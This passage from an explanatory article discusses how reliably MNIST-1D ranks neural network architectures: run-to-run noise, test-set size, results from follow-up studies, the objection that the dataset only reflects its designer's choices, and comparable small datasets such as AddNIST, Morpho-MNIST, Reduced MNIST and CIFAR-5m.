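The MLPs' scores cover a range more than three times as wide as the CIFAR-10 networks' scores, but they vary about nine times as much from run to run. Relative to that noise, CIFAR-10 separates its eight networks better. The networks are different, so this isn't a direct comparison of the datasets, but it shows that a wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. The two best MLPs, at 64.6% and 64.3%, are indistinguishable even after 30 runs each.

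Much of the noise probably comes from the small test sets. At 60% accuracy, having only 1,000 test examples would alone give a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A small test set also makes it easier to pick settings that suit its examples, which may be why tuning on the test set inflated scores more on MNIST-1D. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight models on the test set, the models' average ranking stayed the same on both datasets.

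Unlike MNIST and CIFAR, a generated dataset can be enlarged to measure accuracy more precisely. According to the project's GitHub page, users can change the default sizes, and Fregonara and colleagues did so for one network, using 10,000 examples each for training, validation and testing. A test set of 10,000 would narrow the interval around a 94% score to 0.5 points, and a test set of a million would narrow it to 0.05. A million signals contain 40 million numbers, which is fewer than MNIST's training set contains.

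A researcher can also generate a new test set after making every other choice. It would come from exactly the same population as the old one, which Recht and colleagues could not guarantee for their new CIFAR-10 images. The labels would be correct by construction, although noise could still make some signals ambiguous. More test examples would not remove the variation between training runs. Published scores also can't be compared when researchers each generate data with their own settings, so the project also offers a fixed copy of the default data.

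### Three more networks

In *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, Beebe, Uzor and colleagues (2026) added a ResNet, a temporal convolutional network and a dilated convolutional network. A dilated filter skips positions, so it covers a longer stretch of the signal with the same number of weights. A temporal convolutional network normally combines dilated filters with shortcut connections and uses only current and earlier values.

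Beebe and colleagues tested every model after 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 training steps. The dilated and temporal networks did best each time, followed by the ResNet, then the ordinary convolutional and recurrent networks, the MLP and logistic regression. According to the paper, the top two approached or exceeded the human score of 96% within 1,000 steps and were nearly perfect after 2,000. The paper shows the new networks' scores only in charts, without exact accuracies, and mentions no repeated runs or error margins.

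These results support ranking the models in broad groups, but they don't establish which of the two leaders is better. The MLP is so far behind that neither sampling error nor an unlucky seed could plausibly explain the gap. But two models that score about 98% each make about 20 errors on 1,000 examples, and if they share none of those errors, a difference of ten could be chance.

It is also unclear what we can learn about the designs from the ranking. As Beebe and colleagues describe their implementation, the temporal network has no dilation. It resembles their ResNet with more blocks and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its lead over the ResNet could therefore come from depth or dropout.

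They credit the dilated network's success to its ability to relate distant parts of the signal, and say that its field of view grows exponentially with depth. With a dilation of 2 in all three layers, it grows by four positions per layer, from 5 to 9 to 13. The ResNet's convolutions cover 15 positions, so a wider view can't explain why the dilated network beat it. Both views are wide enough to contain a whole digit. The ResNet halves the resolution of the signal in its first layer, while the dilated network keeps all 40 positions, and this difference may matter more. Testing this would require training a version of the ResNet without the halving, using several seeds.

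### Does MNIST-1D only find what its designer put in?

If a designer scatters digits across random positions, models that treat all positions alike will do better. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mnist1d*, suggests using large amounts of padding and shifting to study the advantage of a translation-invariant model such as a convolutional network. The 26-point gap is therefore partly due to the designer's choice of settings, and other settings would presumably give a different gap.

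The objection rules out one use of the dataset. A high score on MNIST-1D isn't evidence that convolution suits photographs, speech or anything else, because the dataset contains no independent information about how often patterns move around in those data. The size of the gap between models on MNIST-1D also doesn't predict the gap on CIFAR-10.

This argument is weaker when the question is whether a given model can exploit a known structure, because knowing what the data contain is then an advantage. For instance, an experimenter who doubts that the permutation control works can check it on a dataset whose spatial structure is known. With CIFAR-10, nobody knows in advance how much of the label depends on shape, colour or background.

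The design also leaves many results open. It favours models that can find a pattern anywhere, but it does not determine how many examples an MLP needs to compensate for lacking that ability. Greydanus found that pooling, which summarises a filter's responses over neighbouring positions, helped when there were few training examples and made little difference when there were many. Pruned networks kept much more of their advantage when Greydanus reversed every signal, which keeps neighbouring values together, than when the values were shuffled. Greydanus had built local structure into the signals, but that did not guarantee that pruning would find it. Other experiments on MNIST-1D, such as those on double descent and learned activation functions, do not test which architecture performs best. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) adds another such experiment,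 on self-supervised learning, which trains on examples without labels.

Natural datasets also reflect their makers' choices. MNIST's creators centred every digit, and CIFAR's labellers chose photographs with one prominent object. But MNIST-1D's choices are parameters in a program, so the most useful reply to the circularity objection would be to vary them and plot each model's score as the maximum shift rises from 0 to 48. If the MLP caught up with the convolutional network at zero, the shifts would explain the whole gap. Otherwise, something else, such as locality, would have to explain the rest.

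### Other designs

Several other small datasets give the experimenter control over something that MNIST and CIFAR hold fixed.

| Dataset | What the experimenter can vary | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | shift, noise, slope, signal length, number of examples | ten templates behind every example |
| AddNIST and its relatives | the rule that turns images into labels | less useful once developers know them |
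| Morpho-MNIST | thickness and damage of pen strokes | still only handwritten digits |
| Reduced MNIST | number of training images per class | scores depend on which images are in the set |
| CIFAR-5m | number of training images, up to millions | artificial images with automatic labels |

An AddNIST label is the sum of the image's three digits minus one, so 2, 9 and 4 give the label 14. MultNIST uses the last digit of the product, because in AddNIST larger digits always mean a higher label. Geada and colleagues point out that someone who knows the rule can solve AddNIST by splitting the colour channels, classifying each digit and adding. A digit classifier as good as VGG-11 would get all three digits right about 98.9% of the time. The best automatically designed network reached 97.9%, and the best standard one 94.9%. Because AddNIST has a known solution, researchers can estimate how much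 room for improvement remains, which is hard to do on CIFAR-10.

These datasets also show large differences between sets of candidate designs. Random search reached 97.1% on AddNIST with one set and 34.2% with another. On CIFARTile, it reached 90.7% with the first set and 24.8% with the second, which is no better than guessing.

Geada and colleagues kept the datasets secret during a competition and gave them misleading shapes and sizes, such as 50,000 training images, the same number as CIFAR. When they asked participants what the development datasets contained, most recognised the kind that a person could solve, but nobody identified the kind that, for example, encodes words as patterns of dots. Publishing a dataset ends this protection, and the researchers expect developers to start designing for these eight as well, so the field will keep needing new ones.

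Morpho-MNIST, which Daniel Castro and colleagues introduced in 2019, provides measurements of stroke length, thickness, slant, width and height for each original MNIST digit. It also includes tools that thin or thicken the strokes, add local swellings or break the lines. An experimenter can train on ordinary digits and test on thicker ones, or check whether a model's internal features encode slant. MNIST-1D offers similar control over synthetic signals. Morpho-MNIST uses real handwriting, but its measured properties correlate with the classes, since a 1 is usually narrower than a 0, so separating the effects of shape and class takes care.

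Reduced MNIST changes only the size of the training set. To improve on the 92.1% reached with ten images per digit, Nielsen tried automatically searching for better training settings, letting several networks vote and penalising large weights. Training on so few images makes the task hard enough to separate methods again, without any new data. The test set still has 10,000 digits, so it adds little sampling error, but the score can depend heavily on which 100 images are used for training. A fair comparison would draw many training sets and train every method on each of them.

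CIFAR-5m, by contrast, is much larger than CIFAR-10. Preetum Nakkiran, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi created it in 2020 by sampling millions of images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labelling them with a strong classifier. They used it to compare a network trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 images with one trained on new images at every step. The second network needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. The two had similar test errors until the first had nearly fitted its training set.

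Researchers could also use CIFAR-5m to test whether an MLP overtakes a convolutional network when both train on the same data, at least up to 100 times the size of CIFAR-10. However, the images come from a generator trained on only 50,000 photographs, and the labels include the mistakes of the classifier that assigned them. A model might do best on CIFAR-5m partly because it imitates that classifier best, so the result would need checking on real photographs.
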